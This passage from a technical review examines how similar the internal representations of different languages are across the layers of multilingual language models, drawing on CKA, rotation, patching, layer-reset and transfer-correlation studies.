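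The shape of the curve is more informative because it doesn't require comparing models. In the hybrids, similarity changed abruptly around the full-attention layers, typically rising just before each one. The largest jump came at the first full-attention layer in all four hybrids and in a fifth, Ling-2.6-flash. Models that combine full attention with sliding-window attention, in which each token can use only the most recent tokens, had smooth curves, so mixing two kinds of layer is not enough to make the curve jagged.

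A second measurement, which doesn't use SoftCKA, supports this. The Qwen and Ring models are mixtures of experts: each layer contains many small feed-forward networks, and a router picks a few of them for every token. In the ordinary versions, the router's choices for a sentence and its translation began to converge straight away, but in the hybrids they hardly converged until after the first full-attention layer. The smooth rise seems to depend on the type of attention, and not only on training with many languages.

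### Why similarity falls near the output

The usual explanation for the late fall is that the last layers must choose words in a particular language. A model scores each vocabulary entry by taking the dot product of the top-layer vector h with an output vector w for that entry. To fill the same gap in French and English, it needs

h_fr · (w_chien − w_dog) > 0 and h_en · (w_chien − w_dog) < 0

so the two top-layer vectors can't be identical.

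This accounts for languages moving apart, but not for a fall in CKA or ANC. A single offset that raised the scores of all French words could satisfy both conditions without changing either index. For CKA to fall, the sentences must also be arranged differently in each language. This could happen because languages differ in word order and in how they divide up meanings. For example, a causal model may have to predict "black" after "the" in English but "chat" after "le" in French. Two sentences about different black things then have the same next word in English but different next words in French.

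The most direct test for encoders predates most of this work. Models like mBERT use one table of vectors both to represent input tokens and to score the words they predict. Chung, Févry and colleagues (*Rethinking embedding coupling in pre-trained language models*, 2020) separated the two tables and gave the output vectors 128, 768 or 3,072 coordinates, while keeping the same 12 layers. Using the method of Pires and colleagues, they tested how often the German vector nearest to an English sentence's vector was that of its translation.

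With output vectors of 128 coordinates, accuracy dropped sharply after layer 8. Larger output vectors raised accuracy and made the decline from layer 7 to layer 11 less steep, as we would expect if a larger output table helps more with choosing words and the upper layers need to specialise less. In all three models, accuracy was still lower at the last layer than at the one before it. The models with larger tables also predicted masked words better (62.3% correct for the largest, against 59.0% for the smallest), so some of the gain may come from better training overall.

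There is also causal evidence that the late layers of generative models help determine the output language. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) uses a tool that breaks a model's computation into features, and finds language-specific ones mainly in the early and late layers. Switching off the late features for one language and adding those for another moved words of the second language well up the model's ranking of possible next words. However, the experiment doesn't show that these features lower CKA.

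A study of machine translation offers more indirect support. In *One Model to Translate Them All?*, Gain, Singh and Ekbal (2026) fine-tuned eight copies of Qwen-2.5-3B, each to translate between English and one Indian language in one direction. A causal model processes the source text and its translation as one sequence, so they averaged the vectors of each part separately. They then computed CKA between each copy and the other three that translate in the same direction.

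| Direction | Source text, layer 36 | Translation, layer 35 | Translation, layer 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Hindi | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.25 |
| English to Bengali | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| English to Tamil | 0.97 | 0.69 | 0.12 |
| English to Telugu | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.10 |
| Hindi to English | 0.62 | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| Bengali to English | 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| Tamil to English | 0.43 | 0.92 | 0.78 |
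| Telugu to English | 0.48 | 0.95 | 0.83 |

When the copies of the model translated out of English, their representations of the English source were still very similar at layer 36, the last layer, but the similarity between their representations of the translations fell sharply there. When all the copies translated into English, their representations of the translations remained very similar. We would expect this pattern if the final layer reorganises its vectors around the words of the output language.

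However, these scores compare separately fine-tuned checkpoints rather than two languages in one model, so they are only indirect evidence about the fall in similarity in the late layers. Fine-tuning alone can produce low scores. On Tamil translations, the CKA between the original model and its fine-tuned copy was only 0.15 at layer 36, even though the language was the same.

Gain and colleagues also combined the weights of the four copies that translate out of English into one model. The merged model translated poorly, averaging 23.7 out of 100 on chrF, which measures the overlap in character sequences with a reference translation. Replacing its last five layers with those from the copy for the target language raised the score to 36.4, while replacing five other layers chosen at random raised it only to 25.0. Much of what is specific to producing one language evidently lies near the output,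 at least after this kind of fine-tuning.

If word choice causes the fall, similarity should stay high when two inputs require the same output. Kudugunta and colleagues' translation model fits this prediction. Its source languages kept converging up to the top of the encoder when the output was always English. *Under the Shadow of Babel* (2025) describes a possible case in causal models. When a model correctly solved both the English and the Chinese version of a reasoning problem, the final token's vectors were relatively similar in the last layers. This result supports the explanation if both versions required the same answer token, but counts against it if the answers were in different languages.

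The middle layers can still contain language-specific information. In Llama 3.2 1B, *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* (2026) found three clear clusters of sentences, one for each language, both at layer 8 and at layer 16, the last layer. CKA does not detect such clusters because it centres each language's representations separately. The late fall in CKA is therefore better described as a change in how, and how strongly, languages differ than as a switch from language-neutral to language-specific representations.

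## Controlled training: what produces the similarity

Similarity curves from finished models can't show what caused the similarity. In mBERT, for example, the languages share a vocabulary and twelve layers of weights, and their training text comes from Wikipedias that cover many of the same subjects. To separate these possible causes, researchers have trained new models whose languages share less or nothing.

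### Taking away what two languages share

Wu and colleagues trained masked-word encoders with eight layers of 768 neurons, each on English and one other language (French, Russian or Chinese). They fine-tuned each model on English examples of a task and tested it in the other language. When the languages shared everything, accuracy on XNLI averaged 70.2%. They then repeated the training with one or more things kept separate between the languages, and measured how many points the scores changed on XNLI, finding names and parsing.

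| What the languages no longer shared | XNLI | Names | Parsing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of text (Wikipedia for English, web text for the other) | −1.4 | −6.2 | −2.5 |
| Subwords | −1.1 | −2.4 | −0.9 |
| Input and output word vectors | −4.5 | −4.1 | −1.8 |
| Layers 1–3 | −3.4 | −5.3 | −2.8 |
| Layers 1–6 | −22.6 | −38.7 | −17.8 |
| Word vectors and layers 1–6 | −29.6 | −47.1 | −33.3 |

Adding a language prefix to every vocabulary entry removed shared subwords, so "Paris" in English and "Paris" in French became two unrelated tokens. This barely affected XNLI accuracy. Giving each language its own first three layers reduced accuracy only slightly more, but separating six of the eight layers reduced it much more. When the word vectors were also separate, accuracy in Chinese was 34.4%, about what guessing would give.

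The fine-tuning method may also have contributed to the large drop. Wu and colleagues froze the layers that the languages didn't share, so a model with six separate layers could adapt only its top two to the task. But the same restriction applied to every language pair, and French still reached 61.9% while Chinese fell to 37.4%, so most of the loss in Chinese must come from a poorer match between the languages.

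The finding about subwords has not held up in causal models. *False Friends Are Not Foes* (Kallini, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2025) trained small bilingual models on English and one of six other languages, and renumbered the second language's tokens to control how many it shared with English. XNLI accuracy in the second language ranged from 48% to 75% with full overlap and from 33% to 43% with none. Accuracy in English barely changed, so the models without overlap had learned the task but mostly could not apply it in the second language.

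Masked-word training may produce the similarity by creating links between languages that a causal model lacks. Both languages use the same mask symbol, and the random words that replace some tokens can come from the other language. Dufter and Schütze (2020), in *Identifying Elements Essential for BERT's Multilinguality*, tested such links with a small BERT and an artificial language, "Fake-English". Fake-English is English with a new number for every token, so the two languages have identical grammar and no words in common. The paper's score is the average accuracy of matching words and sentences to their translations by nearest vector, at the input and at layer 8.

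The standard model scored 0.70. Giving each language its own special tokens lowered the score to 0.66, and training without random replacements lowered it to 0.68. Separate position vectors, which encode where a token stands in the sentence, lowered it much more, to 0.30, and all three changes together lowered it to 0.12. The models still predicted masked words about as well as before.

So the mask symbol and the foreign replacements are probably not enough to explain why Wu and colleagues' models worked without shared subwords and the causal models didn't. The models also differ in their training text and in whether their predictions use the words to the right. Kallini and colleagues suggest that longer training or a different model size might change their result.

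### CKA between separate models

Wu and colleagues also took the sharing away completely. They trained one BERT per language and used CKA to compare the English model's mean-pooled XNLI sentences with another model's translations. For a lower bound, they ran the translations through an encoder with random weights. These are the scores for English and French:

| Layer | One bilingual model | Two separate models | Untrained encoder for French |
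|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.46 |
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| 5 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| 6 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| 7 | 0.67 | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| 8 | 0.62 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Average | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.46 |

Wu and colleagues describe the separate models as slightly less similar than the bilingual ones. This fits the lower layers, and English and Chinese, where the averages are 0.56 and 0.57, but it understates the difference in the upper layers in French. There, at layer 7, the separate models score half as high as the bilingual model and barely higher than the untrained encoder.

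Differences between languages don't explain all of the shortfall. The researchers trained a second English model from different starting weights and gave it paraphrases made by translating the English sentences into French and back. Its average CKA with the first English model was 0.59, the same as the average between the separate English and German models.

The untrained encoder's score of 0.46 is a reason to interpret all these scores cautiously. An encoder with random weights has learned nothing about French, so its similarity to a trained English model must come from things like sentence length, punctuation and repeated words, and partly from chance.

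### An early peak that later papers overlooked

In the bilingual models, similarity was highest at layer 1 for all four language pairs, and Wu and colleagues report that the first few layers were the most similar. Similarity then stayed nearly level for several layers in French and German, and fell towards the output. Unlike in mBERT and XLM-R, it did not rise towards the middle layers.

Later papers nevertheless cite the study as support for the middle-layer peak. Del and Fishel group it with Muller and colleagues' study as showing that languages align with depth and separate only moderately towards the end. *Similarity of Sentence Representations in Multilingual LMs* (Del and Fishel, 2021), an earlier version of their argument, says that the study "directly supports" Muller and colleagues' conclusion. The study supports the late fall in similarity but not the rise, apart from the step between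 the initial vectors and layer 1.

Both groups used linear CKA and mean pooling without special tokens, so the index and the pooling can't explain the disagreement. The text can't explain it either, because Del and Fishel found a peak at layers 7 and 8 with XNLI sentences. The remaining explanation is the difference between the models, since Wu and colleagues' models have eight layers instead of twelve and were trained on two languages instead of about a hundred.

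The number of languages could matter because they all share one vocabulary. The bilingual models' vocabularies come from 80,000 merges of character sequences for two languages, while mBERT's has about 120,000 entries for 104. mBERT therefore has to split more words into pieces, and its lower layers may need to combine those pieces before sentences in different languages can have similar representations. This is a guess, and testing it would require models that differ only in the number of languages or layers.

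Surface properties also appear to contribute more to the high similarity at layer 1 than to the lower similarity in later layers. The untrained encoder scores 0.55 at layer 1 and 0.28 at layer 8, and the bilingual model's lead over it in French grows from 0.19 to 0.34. The lead is largest at layer 7 or 8 for all four pairs. Subtracting the untrained score to remove the effect of surface properties would be wrong, however, because it compares a trained network with a random one.

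### Rotating one model onto another

CKA ignores rotations, so a high score between separate models suggests that a rotation could map one onto the other. Wu and colleagues looked for it with a method called Procrustes alignment. Given matched tables X and Y, the method finds the W that minimises

‖XW − Y‖²_F, subject to WᵀW = I

The constraint allows only rotations and reflections, which preserve all distances and angles within a language. A single singular value decomposition, XᵀY = UΣVᵀ, gives the solution W = UVᵀ.

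They fitted W on 10,000 XNLI sentence pairs and then used it to search for translations in a different collection. CKA and search accuracy correlated above 0.9 for each of the four language pairs, and both were highest in the lower layers. This supports CKA as a measure of geometry. However, the search allowed for a rotation between languages, as CKA does, so the result doesn't show that CKA predicts how well languages match without one.

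A rotation could also transfer a skill between models. The researchers trained a parser on top of the English model's lower layers, ran Chinese sentences through the same layers of the Chinese model, rotated the resulting vectors and gave them to the English parser. This procedure worked reasonably well for both parsing and finding names, though usually not as well as a bilingual model. Switching between models worked best at the middle layers, even though CKA was highest near the bottom.

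### Nine languages, nine models

*Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (Zhou, Salhan and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to causal models and added the control that the earlier study lacked. It used Goldfish models, each trained on text in a single language. The nine main models cover English, Spanish, French, German, Russian, Hindi, Arabic, Chinese and Japanese. They have the same 12-layer architecture but separate weights, vocabularies and training text.

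For each of the 36 language pairs, the researchers computed CKA on translated sentences, then shuffled one language's sentences and computed it again. With mean pooling on FLORES, the last-layer average was 0.72 for translations and 0.15 after shuffling. Their scores for individual pairs average about 0.79 and 0.23 instead, but the gap is almost the same. When they compared aligned words instead of whole sentences, the scores were 0.38 and 0.03. Translated sentences scored higher than shuffled ones for every pair and at every layer.

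English text leaking into the other corpora probably didn't cause the similarity. In samples of 5,000 lines from each of the eight corpora, at most 0.1% of lines were identifiably English. The result also doesn't depend on the Goldfish design. Five models from different research groups, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters each, averaged 0.71 for translations and 0.18 after shuffling.

Similarity grew with the amount of training text at every step from 5 to 1,000 megabytes. The models also got larger between 10 and 100 megabytes, which may explain part of that increase, but similarity also rose between tiers with equal model sizes. Pairs of languages with similar syntax scored higher (the correlation with syntactic distance was −0.64). These models have entirely separate vocabularies, yet they show a pattern similar to the family tree in mBERT. Shared subwords therefore can't be necessary for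 such a pattern, although Singh and colleagues had attributed the mBERT tree largely to them.

CKA for English and French was nearly flat across layers, whereas it rose and fell in mBERT and declined steadily between Wu and colleagues' separate BERTs. When Zhou and colleagues compared two English models of different design, the curve was U-shaped. The shape of a CKA curve evidently depends on how the models were built and trained, not only on the use of translated sentences.

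The flat curve hides some variation. After a Procrustes rotation, matching sentences to their translations worked best in layers 6 to 8, where accuracy for English and French reached 98%. The last layer gives the clearest picture of what CKA leaves out:

| Last layer, average over 36 pairs | CKA | Correct translation is nearest |
|---|---|---|
| Vectors as they are | 0.71 | 0.2% |
| After rotation | 0.71 | 88.7% |

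The rotation takes the search from practically useless to mostly right.

Rotation still leaves large errors. At layer 8, the difference between the rotated English vectors and their targets in French, Russian, Chinese or Arabic was 79% to 93% as large as the target vectors. About nine tenths of that error lay outside the ten directions in which the target varies most. The separate models are therefore much more similar along the directions of greatest variation, which CKA weights most heavily, than along the others.

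### Moving a fact from an English model to a German one

Zhou and colleagues tested whether the matching geometry affects what the models do or is only a by-product. They used activation patching, replacing some of a model's internal vectors while it runs and observing the effect on its output.

Suppose the researchers give the English model "The capital of Italy is" and save its vectors for "Italy" at every layer. They then give the German model the German for "The capital of France is" and, from a chosen layer upwards, replace its vectors for "Frankreich" with the rotated English vectors for "Italy". If the rotation preserves the vectors' meaning, the German model should now assign a higher probability to "Rom". The researchers fitted the rotation on vectors for whole sentences and did not adjust it for this task.

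The 30 countries give 870 such combinations, and each counts as a success if the probability of the new answer rises. Random vectors with the same mean and covariance as the English ones succeeded about half the time. Rotated English vectors succeeded in 66% to 85% of cases, depending on the receiving model (French, German, Spanish, Japanese or Chinese). Vectors from the receiving model itself, which set the upper limit, succeeded in 76% to 98% of cases.

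Without the rotation, the English vectors did clearly worse than random ones. The English model's vector for Italy is still a structured signal in the German model, but it points in the wrong direction.

A rise in the probability of "Rom" doesn't mean it became the top answer, although the paper says that the patch "flips" the German model's prediction. The 85% for German comes from the best starting layer; with a fixed one it was 80%. A patch could also succeed by making all capitals more likely. A more flexible linear map did this, often raising the original capital's probability more than the new one's, so the researchers dropped it from their main results.

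The rotation did better than random vectors on six other kinds of fact, such as which country a city is in (75% against 43%). For three of the seven kinds, the samples were too small to be sure of the difference. Together, the experiments are good evidence that separately trained models use corresponding directions for some of the same facts.

### What joint training adds

If two models that share no weights can reach a CKA of 0.7, a similar score between languages inside mBERT doesn't show that those languages use the same neurons. A single model could have separate sets of English and French features in different directions, and the CKA between them would be as high as it is between the two models.

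Joint training can add a common coordinate system, in which a direction means the same thing in both languages and no rotation is needed. Multilingual encoders have one to a considerable extent. Pires and colleagues matched more than half of mBERT's German sentences to their English counterparts using only a shift, and Del and Fishel found neuron-by-neuron correlations of about 0.7. When Wu and colleagues also applied their rotation to the bilingual models, it improved parsing but not named-entity recognition, as we would expect if the languages were already mostly aligned.

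Wu proposes that this happens because text in each language leads a model to arrange its representations in a similar way, and the arrangements overlap when both languages share the same weights. The original study explained it in terms of limited capacity, some of which a model can save by representing similar meanings once.

Dufter and Schütze's results partly support the economy argument. Their standard model, with 64 neurons per layer, scored 0.70. A version with 768, more than such a small corpus needs, scored 0.58. When they gave each language its own position vectors, the small model scored 0.30 and the large one 0.01. Spare capacity seems to lower the score most when little else links the languages.

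Shared weights therefore do not guarantee a common coordinate system. Whether a neuron plays the same role in every language depends on the training, although Del and Fishel describe the neurons of a single model as aligned in advance.

Joint training can also affect the geometry. In the upper layers of Wu and colleagues' encoders, CKA between English and French was much higher in the bilingual model than between separate models. Upper-layer similarity in a masked-word encoder may therefore be stronger evidence of joint training's effect than the same score near the bottom, where separate models score just as high.

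### The same world, the same statistics

One objection is that separate models may be similar only because their training data are similar, in which case the comparison has no bearing on what happens inside a multilingual encoder. English and German texts describe the same countries, events and people, and corpora in any two languages share statistical regularities.

The shuffled control deals with part of this. Shuffling keeps every sentence and every word frequency, so general statistics can't account for the gap between 0.72 and 0.15. But it also breaks the match in length, names and punctuation between a sentence and its translation, so Zhou and colleagues are too quick to credit the whole gap to meaning. The untrained encoder in the earlier study is a stricter comparison, and the separate English and French models scored only 0.12 higher than it on average. Patching is better evidence,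 because sentence length and punctuation carry no information about which capital a German model should favour.

The objection that languages look similar because they describe the same world is probably right, and Zhou and colleagues give much the same explanation. But it makes CKA weaker evidence that languages share features. If common subject matter can produce the same geometry in two separate networks, it can also produce it in two separate sets of features within one network.

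Shared subject matter doesn't seem to be enough to give two languages a common coordinate system. Dufter and Schütze reversed the word order of every Fake-English sentence, which left its content and statistics the same as those of English. A model trained only on reversed English would face nearly the same task as one trained on English, so we would expect the two models to have similar geometry. But in a single network trained on both languages, the reversal lowered the score for finding translations from 0.70 to 0.01.

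The content of the training text still makes some difference. When Dufter and Schütze trained each language on a different half of the text, the score fell to 0.25, though this also halved the amount of training text for each language. In Wu and colleagues' larger models, pairing Wikipedia in one language with general web text in the other reduced performance only slightly, except at finding names.

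Kallini and colleagues trained the causal models without shared subwords on translated sentences, so both languages described the same things, but transfer still failed. High CKA between the two languages in those models would show directly that one network can hold the same geometry twice, once for each language, without being able to use what it learns in one language in the other. However, they measured only the cosine similarity of individual tokens. Without shared subwords, tokens with similar meanings in the two languages were still somewhat closer than tokens with different meanings, but the difference was much smaller than with full overlap.

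## Whether similarity between languages matters for transfer

If transfer depends on similarity between languages, damaging the layers that produce this similarity should reduce performance much more on other languages than on the language used for fine-tuning. Muller and colleagues tested this on mBERT.

### Resetting layers before fine-tuning

They replaced the pretrained weights of two neighbouring layers with random ones, kept the other ten layers unchanged, and fine-tuned the whole model on a task in one language. They then compared its scores with those of an ordinary fine-tuned mBERT, in the fine-tuning language and in others. If only the scores in other languages fall, pretraining must have given those two layers something that transfer depends on and that the fine-tuning data can't replace.

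The tasks were parsing (linking each word to the word it depends on), part-of-speech tagging and named-entity recognition. The study covered 17 languages and averaged five runs per setting. These are the results for models fine-tuned on English, with the original scores in the first row and the changes in points below:

| Layers reset | Parsing, English | Parsing, others | Tagging, English | Tagging, others | Names, English | Names, others |
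|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.98 | 53.23 | 96.51 | 79.37 | 83.30 | 64.17 |
| 1–2 | −0.96 | −15.77 | −0.30 | −8.94 | −2.66 | −8.28 |
| 3–4 | −0.66 | −6.51 | −0.25 | −2.49 | −2.14 | −5.09 |
| 5–6 | −0.93 | −3.39 | −0.40 | −1.66 | −1.43 | −3.07 |
| 7–8 | −0.55 | −1.47 | 0.00 | −0.88 | −0.63 | −0.79 |
| 9–10 | +0.04 | +0.29 | +0.05 | +0.20 | −0.23 | −0.47 |
| 11–12 | −0.09 | +1.00 | +0.02 | −0.14 | −0.12 | −0.13 |

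Resetting layers 1–2 lowered parsing scores by less than one point in English but by nearly 16 points on average in the other languages, with losses ranging from 4 points in Arabic to 32 in Czech. Resetting deeper layers did less damage, and resetting layers 11–12 caused almost no loss. Models fine-tuned on Russian or Arabic showed the same pattern.

Resetting mBERT's lower layers hurt parsing more on text in another language than on English text from an unfamiliar domain. Muller and colleagues fine-tuned the model on English legal, news and Wikipedia text, and tested it on English from other domains. With layers 1–2 reset, parsing scores fell by 0.91 points on literature, 2.14 on web text and 1.97 on tweets. They fell by 5.82 points on French translations of the original test sentences, where only the language differed.

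The control is convincing for parsing, and for entity recognition, where English news lost 1.32 points and French lost 5.14. It is weaker for tagging, where tweets lost 2.38 points and the French translations lost 3.59. The model started with a much lower score on tweets, so the two losses are almost equal as a share of the original score.

Resetting the lower layers reduced both transfer and CKA between languages, but that doesn't prove that one drop caused the other. With all twelve layers reset, the model still reached about 75 on English parsing, against 4 on French, so English training data can evidently teach a model most of what it needs to parse English. After a reset of layers 1–2, fine-tuning on English can therefore repair those layers for English words, but it doesn't train them on Czech words. The model may have lost its knowledge of Czech, and not only the match between Czech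 and English.

This explanation fits the results from Wu and colleagues' bilingual models, which lost only about 3 to 5 points when each language had its own first three layers. The languages need not share their lower layers, as long as pretraining has trained those layers for both languages. But the separate layers fed into shared ones, so they still had to produce compatible vectors. Neither experiment can fully separate a model's knowledge of a language from its alignment of that language with English.

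### Two readings of the upper layers

Muller and colleagues call the upper layers "language-agnostic" because resetting them does no harm. But Del and Fishel conclude that the same layers become language-specific again, because similarity falls there. They call the whole pattern "first align, then translate".

Del and Fishel describe the vectors that the upper layers produce, while Muller and colleagues ask whether a fine-tuned model needs those layers' pretrained weights. During pretraining, the upper layers help choose a missing word in the right language. A tagger doesn't have to do this, because a noun gets the same label in French as in Russian. Fine-tuning can discard the weights for choosing words and train new ones on the vectors from the middle layers. It trains them only on English, but they also work for another language to the extent that its middle-layer vectors resemble the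 English ones.

A harmless reset therefore doesn't show that a layer was language-neutral. Resetting a layer that only chose French words would also be harmless if the new task didn't require French words. The old weights may even hinder parsing slightly. When Muller and colleagues reset layers 11–12 of the model fine-tuned on English, parsing improved in all 16 other languages, by 0.2 to 1.8 points, but not in English. Tagging and entity recognition showed no such gain.

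"Language-agnostic" is too strong a term for the fine-tuned model, since CKA between languages also falls in its upper layers. Some languages also depend on the pretrained weights there, although the averages don't show it. In models fine-tuned for entity recognition in Russian, resetting layers 11–12 lowered scores by 6.0 points in Chinese and 6.9 in Japanese. In models fine-tuned for tagging in Russian, resetting layers 7–8 lowered scores by 9.0 points in French and nearly as much in Italian, Portuguese and Spanish.

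### What the correlations can show

Muller and colleagues also asked whether languages with a higher CKA to English transfer better. They averaged CKA over all layers and correlated it with the transfer gap, the score in the fine-tuning language minus the score in the other language. The rank correlations for the fine-tuned models were 0.76 for parsing, 0.75 for tagging and 0.47 for entity recognition. For pretrained mBERT they were 0.79, 0.82 and 0.43, and layer 6 was the most predictive layer.

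With the gap defined this way, a positive correlation would mean that languages more similar to English transfer worse. Muller and colleagues conclude the opposite, so they presumably reversed the sign of the gap without mentioning it.

Each correlation is based on 17 languages, so a measured value of 0.76 is compatible with a true value from about 0.4 to 0.9, and a measured value of 0.47 is barely compatible with no correlation. The useful sample may be even smaller, because English is one of the 17 and seems to be compared with itself, which gives a CKA of exactly 1 and a gap of zero. Such a point strengthens the correlation but provides no evidence about transfer.

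Even a precise correlation between CKA and transfer would not show that similarity causes better transfer, because both tend to be higher for languages that are close to English or that the model has learned well. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* compared separate models for nine languages and found that CKA rose with similarity in syntax. CKA was also higher for pairs of models that predicted their own languages better (the correlation with average prediction loss was −0.43). These models share no weights, so CKA can follow the relatedness of languages and the quality of models without any transfer taking place.

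Other measures of alignment correlate with transfer more strongly. *When is BERT Multilingual?* (2021), which studied transfer from real languages to artificially altered versions of them, reports correlations of 0.94 for XNLI, 0.93 for entity recognition and 0.89 for tagging. *Exploring the Relationship between Alignment and Cross-lingual Transfer in Multilingual Transformers* (2023) compared weak and strong alignment. Weak alignment requires an item's translation to be its nearest neighbour in the other language. Strong alignment also requires the translation to be nearer than unrelated items in the item's own language. When alignment was measured at the last layer, before fine-tuning, its correlation with transfer was 0.51 to 0.69 for weak alignment and 0.82 to 0.86 for strong alignment.

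A large offset between languages can destroy strong alignment while leaving weak alignment intact. The result therefore suggests that the position of the vectors matters, which CKA does not measure. However, these correlations combine several models, and a model that is better overall may have both better alignment and better transfer.

### CKA as a predictor for African languages

Combining models can do worse than exaggerate a correlation, as a much larger study shows. Idris, Mitra and Eiselen (2026), in *Can Embedding Similarity Predict Cross-Lingual Transfer?*, fine-tuned three encoders for African languages 816 times, once for each available combination of model, task, source language and target language. They covered 12 languages, from Amharic to Zulu. For every pair of languages they also computed five similarity measures on the last layer's mean-pooled vectors, using 1,012 FLORES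 sentences. These are the rank correlations between three of the measures and the score in the target language:

| Task | Model | CKA | Cosine gap | Translation is nearest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | AfriBERTa | 0.03 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Names | AfroXLM-R | −0.04 | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Names | Serengeti | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Tagging | AfriBERTa | 0.16 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Tagging | AfroXLM-R | −0.13 | 0.49 | 0.43 |
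| Tagging | Serengeti | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Sentiment | AfriBERTa | 0.00 | 0.32 | 0.37 |
| Sentiment | AfroXLM-R | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| Sentiment | Serengeti | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.26 |

CKA averaged 0.10 and was statistically significant in only two of the nine cases, both with Serengeti. The cosine gap and the nearest-translation test each averaged about 0.4. Small samples can't explain CKA's weak results, because Idris and colleagues used the debiased estimator.

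The cosine gap is the average cosine similarity of translations minus the average over all pairs of sentences from the two languages. Idris and colleagues offer no firm explanation of why it did so much better, but the algebra suggests one. They scaled every sentence vector to length 1, so the gap works out as

cosine gap = Σᵢ cov(xᵢ, yᵢ)

where xᵢ and yᵢ are the values of neuron i in the two languages. Like CKA, the cosine gap ignores the language offset, but it compares each neuron only with itself, as ANC does. A rotation between two languages can therefore lower the gap and harm transfer while leaving CKA unchanged, which would make the gap the better predictor. Testing this would mean computing CKA before and after removing the best rotation, for the same pairs.

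However, the cosine gap isn't rescaled for how widely each model spreads its sentence embeddings, so its size is not comparable between models. AfriBERTa had the largest average gap (0.035) and the lowest scores in entity recognition, while Serengeti had a gap of 0.004 and much better scores. A larger gap went with better transfer within each model, but the correlation across all three models combined was −0.18.

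Two other differences from the mBERT study may have made CKA a weaker predictor. Idris and colleagues measured it only at the last layer, where languages have usually moved apart, whereas Muller and colleagues averaged it over all layers. Idris and colleagues also predicted the target score itself rather than the gap between languages, so their results partly depend on how hard each target language is. AfriBERTa scored 0.40 on entity recognition in target languages that were in its pretraining data and 0.31 in those that weren't.

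The choice of the last layer can't be the whole explanation. *When English Isn't the Best Teacher* (2026) also computed CKA from last-layer, mean-pooled FLORES vectors, but in generative models that learn a task from examples in the prompt. CKA correlated with transfer substantially more strongly than linguistic similarity did, although the strength of the correlation varied by task and model. For generative models too, comparing neurons may be more informative than comparing whole vectors. *From Neurons to Semantics* (2025) found that scores based on neuron states correlated with transfer at about 0.83, compared with 0.77 for a score based on sentence vectors.

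### Making languages more similar on purpose

A more direct test is to increase the similarity and see whether transfer improves. Veitsman, Liu and Schütze (2026), in *Why Better Cross-Lingual Alignment Fails for Better Cross-Lingual Transfer*, did this with XLM-R Base. They trained it further on translated sentences in one of four language pairs (German–English, English–Kazakh, Japanese–Kazakh and Korean–Kazakh), with the loss

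L = λ_S·L_S + λ_T·L_T + λ_M·L_M

L_S pulls the vectors of translated sentences together and pushes those of other sentences apart. L_T does something similar for tokens, and L_M is ordinary masked-word prediction. Each λ is either 0 or 1, which gives seven combinations per language pair and 28 models in all.

They then fine-tuned every model on English, either in full or by training only a linear classifier on frozen vectors, and tested it in nine other languages. The next table shows four of the combinations. Each entry gives the range of changes in percentage points, across the tested language pairs for retrieval and across the four models for the tasks. Retrieval here is the share of sentences whose translation is among the five nearest vectors at layer 8.

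| Further training | Retrieval | Tagging, full | Tagging, linear | Topics, full | Topics, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masked words only | 0 to +6 | −2 to +2 | +6 to +10 | 0 to +1 | −4 to +2 |
| Tokens only | −67 to −1 | −3 to +1 | −9 to +1 | −4 to −2 | −20 to −6 |
| Sentences only | 0 to +9 | +1 to +2 | +1 to +4 | −1 to 0 | +10 to +15 |
| All three | −2 to +8 | 0 to +4 | −4 to −1 | −1 to +1 | +10 to +13 |

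Pulling sentence representations closer together clearly helped a linear classifier sort sentences by topic. It made almost no difference when the researchers fine-tuned the whole model, but the original model already scored 88%, which left less room for improvement.

Tagging depended on things other than similarity between languages. It improved most with masked-word training alone, which has no term that rewards such similarity. Training on all three objectives improved retrieval for many language pairs but made linear tagging slightly worse.

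The token-only models gave the most surprising results. Their retrieval between Kazakh and English fell by 67 points on average, but after full fine-tuning, topic classification lost only 2 to 4 points and tagging hardly changed. Either a model can transfer without the kind of alignment that retrieval measures, or full fine-tuning restores enough of that alignment. Alignment scores had some value here, since the worst retrieval went with the worst linear topic classification, but they didn't reliably show which kind of training would help.

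Veitsman and colleagues looked for an explanation in the gradients. A gradient gives the direction in which a training objective would change the weights. Let g_a be the gradient of the alignment loss and g_t that of the task loss. A small step of size η that reduces the alignment loss changes the task loss by about

−η · (g_a · g_t)

so it helps the task if the two gradients point the same way, harms it if they oppose each other, and makes no difference if they are orthogonal. For tagging, the cosine between the gradients was between −0.10 and 0.10 in 27 of the 28 models. For topic classification it ranged from −0.05 to 0.18, and was usually highest after training on sentences only.

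These numbers explain why aligning languages may bring little benefit, but they're weak evidence for the conflict that Veitsman and colleagues infer. Orthogonal gradients don't conflict, and unrelated directions in a space with hundreds of millions of dimensions are nearly always close to orthogonal. The gradients also describe the effect of a single small step, while alignment training took thousands of steps.

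The study used cosine distance and retrieval rather than CKA, so it doesn't directly test the CKA curve. It also doesn't show that alignment is irrelevant to transfer. XLM-R was already well aligned for some pairs (Spanish and English sentences had a similarity of about 0.98), so more alignment may help little even if transfer would fail without any.

*Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026), a small experiment with bilingual models trained on arithmetic, suggests that transfer works better where the two languages' representations align. In one set-up with addition and subtraction, the representations tended to line up for the answer zero but not for other answers. A classifier trained in one language to recognise sums equal to zero was right 80.8% of the time in the other language. For sums equal to one, it was right 52.1% of the time, hardly better than guessing.

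### Arabic dialects

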